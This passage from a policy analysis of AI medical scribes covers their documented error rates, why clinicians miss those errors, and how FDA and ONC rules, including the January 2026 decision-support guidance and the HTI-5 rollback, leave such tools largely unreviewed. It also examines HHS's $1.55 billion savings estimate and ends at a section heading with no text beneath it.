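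### Errors in real notes

The study at UC Davis gives a better idea than quality scores do of how likely a note is to contain something dangerous. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts, usually on the same day. They recorded each type of error and rated the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

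| Type of error | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% |
| Hallucination, meaning something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Wrongly included or attributed information from the visit | 9.3% |
| Biased content | 1.1% |

Of the drafts, 68% had no problems and 19 (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another listed a patient as having diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

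The doctors checked the notes from their own visits, so they knew what had happened. But they had volunteered for the pilot and could have been lenient, and they may have forgotten some of the details the scribe left out. The true omission rate could therefore be higher than 18%.

*One note in three* (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, some real and some written for the study, and collected 565 notes. AI systems first proposed 13,678 possible errors in the notes. A filter for importance reduced these to 5,898, and 618 remained after two AI models tried to refute each one.

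Between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard. The 97% figure and the Davis figure of 5.3% can both be right, because the first includes faults that few doctors would bother to fix and the second includes only errors that could seriously hurt someone.

The census also identified a kind of error missing from earlier lists. In one consultation, a clinician explicitly took back a treatment, and two products recorded it as care the patient had received. The model needs to follow the whole conversation to avoid this error, because the note could be false even if every sentence about the treatment were transcribed perfectly.

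Researchers disagree most about omissions. In three earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, but in *One note in three* they made up 23.1%. One likely reason is that *One note in three* used AI to look for them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper, found that language models can check whether a statement in a note is true but do little better than chance at noticing what is missing. When a symptom has been left out, the note has no sentence for the model to compare with the transcript.

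The Wisconsin trial has the same weakness. Afshar and Baumann reported an average thoroughness score of 4.57 out of five across 7,966 notes, but their materials list a language model as the judge of documentation quality. The score is reassuring about invented content and much less so about omissions. Automated judges are cheap enough to check every note a hospital produces, but a hospital that relies on them should still have people compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

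### Why clinicians miss errors

Vendors, hospitals and most researchers rely on the same safeguard, a clinician who reads the draft before signing it. The clinician has one big advantage over any other checker, having been in the room, but memory of the visit fades over the day. A doctor who reviews 20 notes in the evening may not remember whether the fourth patient or the ninth mentioned weight loss.

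The drafts also read well. Topaz told Federal Practitioner that AI tends to "fill gaps with plausible-sounding language", which makes errors harder to catch. Omissions are the hardest to spot, because the remaining text still makes sense and the doctor has to recall the missing fact without a prompt.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

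Those numbers don't apply directly to scribes, because reading a mammogram takes difficult judgment, while a doctor usually knows whether they prescribed 500 mg. But a scribe builds trust the same way the experiment did, with a long run of good results before a bad one, and expertise only partly protected the radiologists.

Editing records offer some clues about what clinicians do with AI drafts. At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, and they signed 14.9% of the notes in one sample without changing anything. Because 68% of the drafts that doctors evaluated needed no correction, this light editing is not evidence of carelessness. The differences between doctors are more informative. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty and writing style explain some of that gap, but the two probably weren't checking equally carefully.

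Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that goes into the chart. This is the most important gap in the evidence on scribes, because nearly every published error rate describes drafts, while clinicians use signed notes to treat patients. A direct test would compare signed notes with recordings of the visits and count the remaining errors.

### How many errors could remain

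The Davis figures allow a rough calculation:

errors left in the record = notes × errors per note × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a doctor writes 20 notes a day, 220 days a year. The physicians at Davis reported 142 errors in 356 drafts, or about 0.4 per note, and 5.3% of drafts had a serious one. That gives about eight errors a day before review and slightly more than one draft a day with a serious error. The share caught is unknown, so the table tries three values:

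| Share the doctor catches | Errors of any kind left per day | Notes with a serious error left per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 117 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 47 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 12 |

Even a doctor who catches 95% of serious errors would sign about one note a month that contains one. Most of those notes will never hurt anybody, because another record contradicts them, a pharmacist questions them, or the patient knows they are wrong. But large health systems produce many notes. Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) reports that Kaiser Permanente physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months. At the Davis rate, if doctors caught 95% of serious errors, around 6,700 notes from those visits would still contain one. Kaiser's actual number could be far lower or higher, because its scribe and doctors are different.

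The calculation leaves out the errors doctors make when they write notes themselves. If a doctor who signs 12 bad notes a year with a scribe would have signed 15 by typing them, the scribe made the records safer. Published studies haven't established whether doctors sign fewer bad notes with a scribe than without one.

Careful checking also uses up the time that scribes save. The JAMA study found an average saving of 16 minutes, which is 48 seconds a visit when spread over 20 visits. That figure already accounts for any checking clinicians did, so one more minute on each note would eliminate the saving. Andrews similarly complained that the time a scribe saves now goes into reviewing its notes.

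### How old the evidence is

Most of the clinical studies tested products from 2023 to 2025:

| Study | When clinicians used the scribes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | June 2023 to August 2025 | Abridge, DAX Copilot, Ambience |
| *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* | February to October 2024 | Abridge |
| Taylor and colleagues | July to August 2024 | Not named |
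| Afshar and Baumann | August 2024 to March 2025 | Abridge |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | November 2024 to January 2025 | DAX Copilot, Nabla |

Language models have improved a lot since then, so the Davis error rates probably overstate the problem for a good scribe in December 2026. The VHA's results are harder to date, because its scribes came from an earlier government-sponsored contest and the vendors are anonymous. *One note in three* and its companion paper, both from August 2026, are the best evidence that serious faults persist in commercial products. Better models can't recover what the microphone didn't pick up, such as a silent examination or a patient's expression.

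Even new results can go out of date quickly. Afshar and Baumann warned that the vendor can change a scribe's software without notice, so doctors may be using a different version in week 15 of a trial than in week 2. They checked usage and documentation data every two weeks for sudden shifts and found none. A hospital that tests a scribe only once, before buying it, lacks this ongoing check.

### One therapist's complaint

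Paul Boyer, the Kaiser Permanente psychotherapist in KFF Health News's May article, found his Abridge scribe "not super useful". He said it was poor at picking up clinical nuance and emotional tone, and that he and his colleagues ended up correcting its notes. He explained that how manic patients speak can matter more than what they say.

Most of the published interviews are more favorable. Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, interviewed 22 Stanford physicians, who described benefits for their workload, lives outside work and attention to patients. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyzed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, 50 of them Abridge users. Some physicians said that drafts needed little editing, while others described extensive corrections as a burden.

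Boyer's complaint is compatible with these results. The JAMA study and both randomized trials covered physicians, and two of the three also covered nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but none covered psychotherapists. A family doctor mostly needs a record of symptoms, findings and prescriptions, which people say aloud, while a therapist may need to record a long silence or a forced laugh. The high speech recognition error rate in mental health settings is another reason to doubt that savings in primary care would carry over to therapy. One therapist's account can't establish how well Abridge works in mental health, but it is a reason for researchers to study therapists separately.

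Kaiser told KFF Health News that it does not require clinicians to use AI. The Permanente Federation, which represents Kaiser's medical groups, also calls the scribe voluntary and says the organization checked its quality before expanding it. Boyer confirmed that he could mostly ignore the tool for now.

Abridge, which supports the federal deregulation, told KFF Health News that it tests each new version against the previous one and, after release, monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments. These checks should work well for faults that annoy clinicians. If a new version starts misspelling a common drug, thousands of doctors will correct it and Abridge will see a jump in edits within days.

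Tracking clinicians' edits and star ratings works much less well for errors that nobody notices. A doctor who overlooks a missing allergy makes no edit and may leave five stars, so the data will look the same as for a perfect note. Edit data also mixes serious corrections with changes of style. Finding the errors that clinicians miss requires comparing signed notes with the recordings, which Abridge's statement did not mention.

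Boyer's main worry was that managers would book more patients because they expected the scribe to save him time, leaving him with more visits and more notes to correct. Kaiser's reply that use is optional doesn't address this, because a manager can shorten appointments for all clinicians, including those who turn the scribe off.

None of the five health systems in the JAMA study required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, and adopters delivered only about one extra visit every two weeks. But hospitals are already counting on other savings. After the trial, the Wisconsin health system cut the number of practitioners with remote human scribes from 250 to 35, reducing its costs by $4.4 million. Doctors there can still decline the AI, but they may have to go back to typing.

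## Whether any federal safety rule covers AI scribes

Ratwani was right that the federal government doesn't vet AI scribes, as long as the scribe only writes notes. No federal agency checks the accuracy of these scribes before or after they go on sale. HIPAA limits what companies can do with recordings of visits, but a scribe that complies can still leave a patient's allergy out of the note. The VHA compared 11 scribes, but as a possible customer rather than a regulator.

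Ratwani's claim is less accurate for a scribe that also suggests a diagnosis, a test or a drug. Such a product may need a model card until 28 December. It may also count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

### Scribes under the certification rules

In HTI-1, ONC defined a predictive tool as technology that supports decision-making, uses a model that learned from training data, and produces output that results in "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis".

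Any scribe that drafts notes with a language model meets the condition about training data. ONC didn't restrict the definition to particular kinds of model, so generative AI can qualify if it meets the other two conditions. It is less clear whether writing a note meets those two.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with knee pain that it is probably arthritis and recommends physical therapy, and the scribe writes both down. The draft isn't really a recommendation, because the doctor made the decisions. But if the doctor never mentions a cause and the scribe puts "likely osteoarthritis" in the assessment, the software has produced its own evaluation, even if the vendor calls it drafting.

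The definition of a predictive tool could be read more broadly to include scribes, since a scribe has to analyze a conversation to pick out what matters, and the next doctor will use the note to make decisions. The American Hospital Association may have had a similar reading in mind, because its comment letter, quoted by KFF Health News, described the cards as covering "a predictive or generative AI application". But this reading would make almost any program that summarizes text a predictive tool, which seems too broad. ONC was also willing to leave some helpful software out altogether, such as "InfoButtons", links that take a clinician from the record to reference material, according to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023).

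A scribe that proposes diagnoses or orders meets the definition much more clearly, because it makes recommendations. A scribe that only prepares the order for a blood test the doctor has just requested aloud probably doesn't meet it. One that suggests billing codes could, because choosing a code is a kind of classification and ONC's definition refers to decision-making in general, not just clinical decisions.

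Even a scribe that met the definition needed no card if a hospital bought it from a separate company. The algorithm requirements covered only certified software, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023).

Ending the cards therefore changes almost nothing for plain note-taking, but it will matter more if scribes take on other tasks. In the final rule, HHS looks forward to products that combine FHIR with Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software and data. A scribe with that access could search ten years of a patient's history during a visit and suggest something the doctor had missed. Under HTI-1, a record vendor that built such a scribe into its certified product would have had to provide a card for it, but that requirement will no longer apply after 28 December.

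### What makes software a medical device

Under federal law, a product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body in some other way. The maker's intention matters more than the code, so a company could sell a program as a typing aid without FDA involvement, but the same program would become a device if the company advertised that it detects heart failure.

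In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. Two of these exclusions matter for scribes that only write notes:

- Software for running a healthcare facility, such as programs for billing and appointments.
- Electronic patient records that do the job of a paper chart. Health professionals must create or review the records, the records must be part of certified health technology, and the software must not be intended to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment.

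Researchers led by Topaz complained that many scribes bypass the FDA because they are classed as administrative tools, according to Medical Economics (2025). That label fits poorly because recording a patient's symptoms has little in common with scheduling appointments. The exclusion for patient records fits better, since a clinician reviews and signs the note. A vendor could also argue that it needs no exclusion because it never intended its scribe to diagnose or treat anyone.

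A scribe's label can affect whether the FDA could later regulate it as a device. Congress let the FDA bring patient record software and clinical decision support back under device rules if the agency finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA would have to identify the software in a formal order, after giving the public a chance to comment. This power does not cover administrative software, so if scribes showed a dangerous pattern of errors, a vendor would have a good reason to insist that its product was administrative.

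Companies first decide for themselves whether their products are medical devices. A vendor that decides its scribe is not a device doesn't have to register it with the FDA, show the agency any test results, or report serious injuries under the device rules. If a scribe omits a penicillin allergy from a patient's note and the patient has a severe reaction, the hospital may investigate and the vendor may fix the fault, but the FDA may never hear about it.

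The exclusions also don't depend on how often a product makes mistakes. A scribe that leaves something important out of one in three notes has the same legal status as one that almost never does, provided both only write notes.

### The four-part test for decision support

The Cures Act has a separate exclusion for clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance for developers, explains how it interprets the four criteria. Software has to meet all of them to escape the device definition:

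1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, who still exercises judgment. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.
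4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The first two criteria can be hard to tell apart. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A program that used the laboratory result could therefore remain outside FDA oversight, while a similar program that used the monitor's readings would be a device.

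Congress's aim is clearest in the fourth criterion. A doctor who can see that a program recommended a drug because of two test results and a published guideline can check the reasoning, while one who sees only the drug's name has to trust the program or ignore it.

A scribe that only writes notes doesn't need this exclusion, because it makes no recommendations. The test matters for the other two products considered here, a sepsis alert and a scribe that proposes a diagnosis.

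### A scribe that proposes a diagnosis

Imagine that the scribe listens to a patient describe chest tightness after meals and adds a line suggesting acid reflux.

An AI scribe probably meets the first criterion. Recording a conversation doesn't measure the patient's body for a medical purpose the way a heart monitor does. This could change if the scribe analyzed the voice itself. For example, if a vendor responded to Boyer's complaint about manic patients by having its scribe measure how fast they speak, the scribe might well become a medical device.

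AI scribes easily meet the second criterion. The FDA describes medical information about a patient as the kind that professionals discuss with each other or with patients when making clinical decisions, and a scribe's transcript consists largely of such discussion.

Whether a scribe meets the third criterion depends on how it presents its suggestion. A list of possible causes for the doctor to consider should pass. A single suggestion doesn't strictly pass, but the FDA says it won't enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of the FDA's examples, a program uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest possible diagnoses, and may give just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA contrasts this with software that establishes a definitive diagnosis.

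The fourth criterion may be the hardest for a scribe to meet. The doctor knows what the patient said, but may not know why the language model suggested reflux instead of angina. The vendor could show the relevant parts of the conversation and link them to a guideline. That would help, as long as the model based its suggestion on the guideline and didn't find the guideline afterward to justify it.

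Another FDA example is fairly close to a scribe that diagnoses. A program drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, and a professional then reviews, revises and finalizes it. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against this program, but it would regulate a version that based its recommendation on information nobody could verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". A vendor that relies on a general-purpose language model may find it hard to show whether the information behind its product's recommendations can be verified this way.

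So a vendor can probably offer diagnostic suggestions without FDA review if it is careful. Otherwise it may be selling an unauthorized device, and a hospital would struggle to detect this during a sales demonstration.

The Cures Act requires the FDA to treat a product's functions separately, so a scribe's note-writing feature doesn't become a device even if its diagnosis feature is one. However, when the FDA reviews the device function, it may consider how the other functions affect it. A scribe that transcribes "no chest pain" as "chest pain" could suggest the wrong diagnosis, so the FDA could look at transcription errors as part of its review. This is probably the most realistic way for the FDA to come to examine the accuracy of a scribe's notes.

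### A sepsis alert

A sepsis alert is much more likely to be a device. One example of a device in the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was a program that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a health professional.

The current guidance seems to lead to the same result. An alert might pass the first criterion if it uses only laboratory results and vital signs that a nurse records every few hours, since the FDA doesn't generally treat occasional measurements as a pattern, but one that reads a continuous heart monitor would fail. Urgency is a problem for both. The FDA says it will keep regulating software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, even where it would leave a longer-term prediction alone. Sepsis can kill within that time, and a nurse who gets an alert has little chance to study the basis for it.

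The FDA has reviewed at least one such product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The agency authorized it in April 2024. By then, many hospitals had already adopted Epic's original sepsis model, which had much the same purpose but no FDA authorization.

The FDA can have authority over a category of software and still leave products on the market that it has never examined, so the legal definition does not prove that patients are protected.

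### What the FDA loosened in January 2026

The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The biggest practical change concerns software that gives one answer instead of several.

An example of the difference is a program that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. Under the 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion, so the FDA regarded the program as a device. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against the program if it meets the other criteria.

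Under the new policy, the FDA still regulates the same calculator if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. The policy also relaxes oversight of a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA would still regulate that program if it analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

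A decent argument for the change was that the old policy encouraged developers to add worse options, because a list could escape review more easily than a single correct answer. If only one antibiotic suits a patient, a program that names it is more useful than one that also lists two worse choices.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, reports that some critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, accused the FDA in 2022 of adding conditions that Congress had not written into the law. They thought the extra conditions held back useful software.

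Lawyers disagree about how large the change was. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) considered them more than minor and thought it unusual that the FDA had not sought public comment first. Both descriptions are defensible. The FDA couldn't change the four statutory criteria, but the maker of a heart risk calculator used to need FDA review and now probably doesn't.

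Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger noted that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. It applies equally to a formula a doctor could work out by hand and to a neural network with millions of parameters, although the neural network would probably be less likely to meet the criterion about reviewing the basis for a recommendation.

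The FDA made the change through guidance and enforcement discretion, so a developer that builds a business on the new policy is relying on the agency not to reverse it. A hospital has a similar problem, because the calculator it buys may still legally be a device, one for which the agency has chosen not to enforce its requirements.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In January, Makary also promised a "new regulatory framework for AI", according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). By August, Kyle Diamantas was acting FDA commissioner, and on August 18 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) noted that the FDA had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to such devices.

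The paper doesn't create any requirements. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stressed that it is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the FDA put 26 questions to the public on five subjects:

- **Risk.** The FDA outlined a possible framework that would assess a product's risk along two axes.
- **Evaluation before sale.** It proposed to assess a product's competencies, first with benchmark tests outside the clinic and then with clinical confirmation, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.
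- **Monitoring after sale.** Riskier products would get closer monitoring.
- **Foundation models.** These are general-purpose models that other companies build into their products. A model's developer could file information about it with the FDA for use in reviews of those products.
- **Agentic AI.** This means systems that carry out a series of steps themselves, such as ordering a test and then acting on the result.

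Testing competencies makes sense for generative AI. A conventional program for reading mammograms does one job, and a company can test it on mammograms with known answers. A language model can respond to almost any question about almost any patient, so nobody can test every use. The FDA could instead require evidence on a range of tasks, then check whether good benchmark results hold when clinicians use the model. Choosing the tasks is difficult because a model might diagnose common conditions well from tidy descriptions and still fail when a frightened patient gives a confused account.

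The proposal on foundation models could spare dozens of companies from separately explaining the same model to the FDA. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing the information would not authorize the model for any medical use. Each company would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. That seems right, because a model that performs well in one product can perform badly in another with different instructions or missing patient data.

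None of this would bring a plain scribe under FDA review. The paper concerns products that are already medical devices, and a discussion paper can't override an exclusion that Congress wrote. But the FDA's answers could matter a lot for a scribe that recommends treatment or places orders itself.

The comment period on the paper ended on 19 October 2026. As of early December, the FDA did not appear to have issued follow-up draft guidance. HHS released HTI-5 a week after comments closed, so ONC was leaving the safety of algorithms to the FDA while the FDA was still asking how to regulate much of the newest software.

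### Tools that neither agency reviews

ONC's argument for leaving algorithms to the FDA is strongest for tools the FDA examines. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*, a commentary on HTI-1, said the rule appeared to add requirements for AI software the FDA already regulated as a device. A developer with FDA authorization for a sepsis alert could reasonably ask why it also had to satisfy ONC.

The argument is much weaker for everything else. This table shows how some common tools fare, assuming that each predictive tool has learned from data. "If built in" means that a developer of certified software supplied the tool as part of its product.

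| Tool | Model card required before 28 December 2026? | FDA review before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only writes notes | Ordinarily no | No |
| Software that suggests billing codes | Possibly, if built in | No, if its purpose is administrative |
| Long-term heart risk calculator | Yes, if built in | Usually no, under the January 2026 policy |
| Program that suggests an antibiotic from the patient's history | Yes, if built in | Usually no, under the January 2026 policy |
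| Scribe that proposes a diagnosis | Yes, if built in | Depends on its design and claims |
| Sepsis alert | Yes, if built in | Yes in principle, but hospitals have used unreviewed products |

The heart risk calculator and the antibiotic program are the clearest examples of the new gap. In January, the FDA announced that it would not regulate many such tools. In October, ONC removed the disclosure requirement that covered them when they came with a certified record system. Nonalgorithmic reported that ONC cited the FDA's role as a reason for the change. Each decision may be defensible on its own, but together they leave a hospital with no federal review of these tools and no federal right to information about them.

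ONC never reviewed whether these tools were safe, so the loss is smaller than it may look from the table. The hospital loses facts it could have used to do its own review. ONC could have dealt with the duplication more narrowly by exempting only FDA-authorized tools from the card requirement.

The FDA's fourth criterion may preserve some disclosure. A developer that wants to stay outside the device rules has to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, which gives it a reason to explain its data and methods. This incentive is weaker than a certification requirement because the developer decides whether it has explained enough, and the FDA may never check. The incentive doesn't apply to billing software or plain scribes, which fall outside the device rules for other reasons.

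Another gap is the models that hospitals build themselves, which never needed a model card. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argued in JAMA Health Forum that Congress should create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centers develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb opposed both leaving these models unregulated and regulating them like commercial devices, and three outside experts supported his plan.

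Gottlieb's plan has some appeal because a large teaching hospital can compare a model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes and correct the model quickly. The plan wouldn't help a rural hospital that buys a finished product and has nobody to run that comparison.

### The case for leaving scribes alone

Many people would see the lack of FDA review for scribes as sensible policy. Congress considered medical software in 2016 and deliberately excluded record-keeping. Hospitals have long used human transcriptionists and dictation programs without FDA approval, although both make mistakes. A doctor reads the draft, can correct it and is responsible for the signed note. A hospital can also stop using a bad scribe the day it finds the problem, whereas removing a faulty hip implant requires surgery.

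Review before sale also works best for products that change slowly. A vendor might update its scribe every few weeks, so a six-month review could end with the FDA authorizing a version no longer in use. Vendors might then delay improvements to avoid another review, leaving doctors with more errors. The expense would be hardest on small companies.

These are strong arguments against full device review for a scribe that only writes notes, but they are less convincing as a case for having no federal safeguard at all. The comparison with dictation is imperfect because a dictation program is designed to reproduce the doctor's own words, while a scribe selects what to include. The argument also depends on doctors catching the errors, and researchers have not yet measured how many remain in signed notes.

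The FDA doesn't treat the presence of a clinician as enough for decision support. It also considers whether the clinician can see the basis for a recommendation and, for the heart risk calculator, how soon the predicted event would happen. Similar reasoning could apply to scribes. A doctor can check a note much more easily if clicking on a sentence plays the matching part of the recording, though this won't help much with omissions.

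Congress could require vendors to report serious errors, or to publish omission rates from a common test, without making them wait for permission to sell each new version. Either measure would cost vendors money, and a common test would need regular updates to keep vendors from tuning their products to it. But hospitals could then compare scribes by name, which the VHA's results don't allow.

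## The case for deregulation: cost, competition and faster adoption

HHS argues that certification takes time developers could spend improving software. When it announced the proposal, ONC estimated that developers would save more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, an average of up to 4,000 hours each, or about a year's work for two full-time employees. That would make little difference to a large vendor, but a company with ten programmers could use the time to fix a confusing order screen.

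HHS also expects lower costs to attract new companies, which would give hospitals more choice, and it wants useful AI to reach patients sooner. Thomas Keane, the National Coordinator, gave an example at an online event in June 2026, transcribed in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). Keane said that twenty years ago, doctors could do little for a stroke beyond giving a clot-dissolving drug. A few months before the event, Keane was reading brain scans at a Philadelphia hospital with software that marks likely strokes, and in less than a minute found a clot in a vessel one or two millimeters wide. Other doctors then pulled it out.

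This argument is serious because a rule that delays a useful tool by a year harms the patients the tool would have helped that year, and safety reports don't record that harm. But Keane's story is better evidence for AI than for deregulation, because the FDA regulates software that analyzes medical images for diagnosis, and HTI-5 doesn't change that.

Secretary Kennedy went further in the fall of 2026, calling AI "much better informed than any doctor in the country", according to The Gilmer Mirror's *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (2026), a reprint of a KFF Health News investigation. A model may well have been trained on more medical literature than any doctor has read, but it can still lack basic facts about the patient.

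### The two executive orders

HTI-5 carries out two of President Trump's executive orders. Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", issued on 31 January 2025, requires agencies to offset the cost of new regulations by eliminating costs from at least ten old ones. ONC cited this order in several of its enforcement notices. HHS bases its claims about competition on Executive Order 14267, "Reducing Anti-Competitive Regulatory Barriers", issued in April 2025.

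Order 14192 is about what companies spend on compliance. Suppose a safeguard costs developers $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm. Removing it would leave the country $2 million worse off, but the agency could still report $1 million in savings. An older order, 12866, is supposed to prevent this by directing agencies to weigh all costs and benefits, including effects on public health and safety. HHS acknowledged in the proposal that this order also applied, and said it expected no costs from deregulation.

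### How HHS reached $1.55 billion

According to Pennic, the final rule's $1.55 billion represents savings of $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing forever, discounted at 7%. Discounting converts future money into its value today. At 7%, $107 next year is worth $100 now. For a saving that never ends, the formula is:

present value = annual saving ÷ discount rate

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 is $1.54 billion. The small difference from the official total probably comes from rounding or timing. The result depends heavily on the rate:

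| Discount rate | Value today of $108.1 million a year forever |
|---|---|
| 3% | $3.6 billion |
| 5% | $2.2 billion |
| 7% | $1.54 billion |
| 10% | $1.1 billion |

HHS's estimate of $1.54 billion in savings uses a fairly high discount rate, which lowers the total, but it also assumes the savings last forever, which raises it. About half of the total comes from years after 2036, and if the savings lasted only ten years they would be worth about $760 million. Ten years seems more realistic to me for any software rule, and HHS already plans new requirements for data exchange.

 

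At the June event, HHS put national health spending at $5.3 trillion in 2024. The rule's annual savings are only about 0.002% of that, or 32 cents per person. They can't do much to lower medical bills directly, so the case for the rule depends on what developers do with the time it saves them.

HHS knew of no published evidence on the yearly cost of keeping a product certified, so it devised its own method for most of the criteria it wanted to remove:

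1. Take the number of hours that HHS had earlier estimated for meeting the criterion.
2. Multiply by a percentage for yearly upkeep, which HHS set by judging things like the complexity of the test and what developers had said about the effort.
3. Multiply by the expected number of certified products.
4. Multiply by $139 an hour, which is the average software developer's wage doubled to cover benefits and overhead.

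For family health history, HHS estimated savings of about $248,000 to $497,000 a year, based on a starting figure of 50 to 100 hours, upkeep of 11% and 325 products. The arithmetic is correct, but the 11% is an educated guess.

HHS estimated the cost of usability testing separately after developers complained that its 2015 figures were far too low. It understood that individual developers were spending more than $200,000 on recurring tests, and it settled on an estimate of $8,000 to $12,000 a year for each function of each product. The developers knew what their tests cost, but they also stood to gain from a high estimate.

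### How much of the saving comes from AI

The proposal's annual savings from removing and revising criteria break down as follows:

| Proposed change | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End model cards and AI risk management | $6.8 million | $58.4 million |
| Remove usability testing | $22.1 million | $33.1 million |
| Remove the 13 privacy and security criteria | $4.1 million | $8.1 million |
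| Other removals and revisions | $48.6 million | $84.1 million |
| Total | $81.6 million | $183.7 million |

The AI provisions therefore account for 8% of the low total, 32% of the high total and about a quarter of the midpoint total. These totals leave out savings from less field-test paperwork and fewer usage reports, so the AI provisions' share of the whole proposal's savings is somewhat smaller.

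The AI range is so wide because HHS didn't know how much work the cards involved. The low estimate, a saving of 211 hours a year per product, assumes a developer spent no time updating cards or reviewing risks. The high estimate is 1,812 hours, most of them from those two tasks. The work depends on how many tools a developer supplies, so a vendor with dozens of predictive tools would save far more than one with a single alert.

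The table also helps explain why HHS could keep the privacy and security criteria without losing much of its total estimated saving. Usability is harder to explain, because if HHS had kept the testing requirement intact, the total should have fallen by at least $22 million a year, but it rose slightly between the proposal and the final rule. Either HHS still expects most of that $22 million, perhaps because developers will attest instead of submitting results, or it raised its other estimates.

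### What HHS did not count

HHS counted developers' time. The only cost it estimated for the proposal was $284,132, for 644 people to spend four hours each reading it. It did not estimate the cost of any extra work for hospitals or harm to patients.

Shifting this work from developers to hospitals could easily increase the total. One vendor can describe its sepsis model once for hundreds of hospitals, but after December each hospital that wants the same facts may have to ask for them or run its own tests. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals. If each spent eight extra hours a year on this, they would offset the hours developers save under HHS's low estimate for AI. Under the high estimate, each would have to spend 70 hours a year. Some hospitals will spend no extra time because they never looked at the cards, but a careful one could spend 70 hours testing a single tool.

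Harm to patients is harder to estimate, and nobody has shown that the rule will cause any. But if preventing a death is worth $10 million, a little below the values federal agencies commonly use, 11 additional deaths a year nationwide would outweigh the $108.1 million. Better software could also prevent deaths, and HHS didn't count either effect.

HHS also said it did not expect developers to change the functions they had already built, but the upkeep percentages in its savings estimate include the effort of maintaining the "underlying functionality" as well as the certificate. A developer that keeps a care plan feature working still has to pay for most of that maintenance. Developers will therefore save the full amount HHS estimated only if they stop maintaining some features, which some clinicians would then probably lose.

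HHS assumed that developers would invest the savings in innovation instead of passing them on directly to hospitals as lower prices, but it believed that users would benefit in the end.

Some economists think agencies make the opposite mistake and understate the cost of rules. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Mulligan, which found that HHS and three other regulators missed $16 in costs for every $1 they reported. Mulligan argued that agencies often count the hours spent on paperwork but neglect wider economic effects. If HTI-5 were typical, the true saving would be about $1.8 billion a year. A saving that large seems unlikely because HHS did count engineering time and usability tests, but its method would miss the cost of delayed products.

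### Would lower costs bring more competition?

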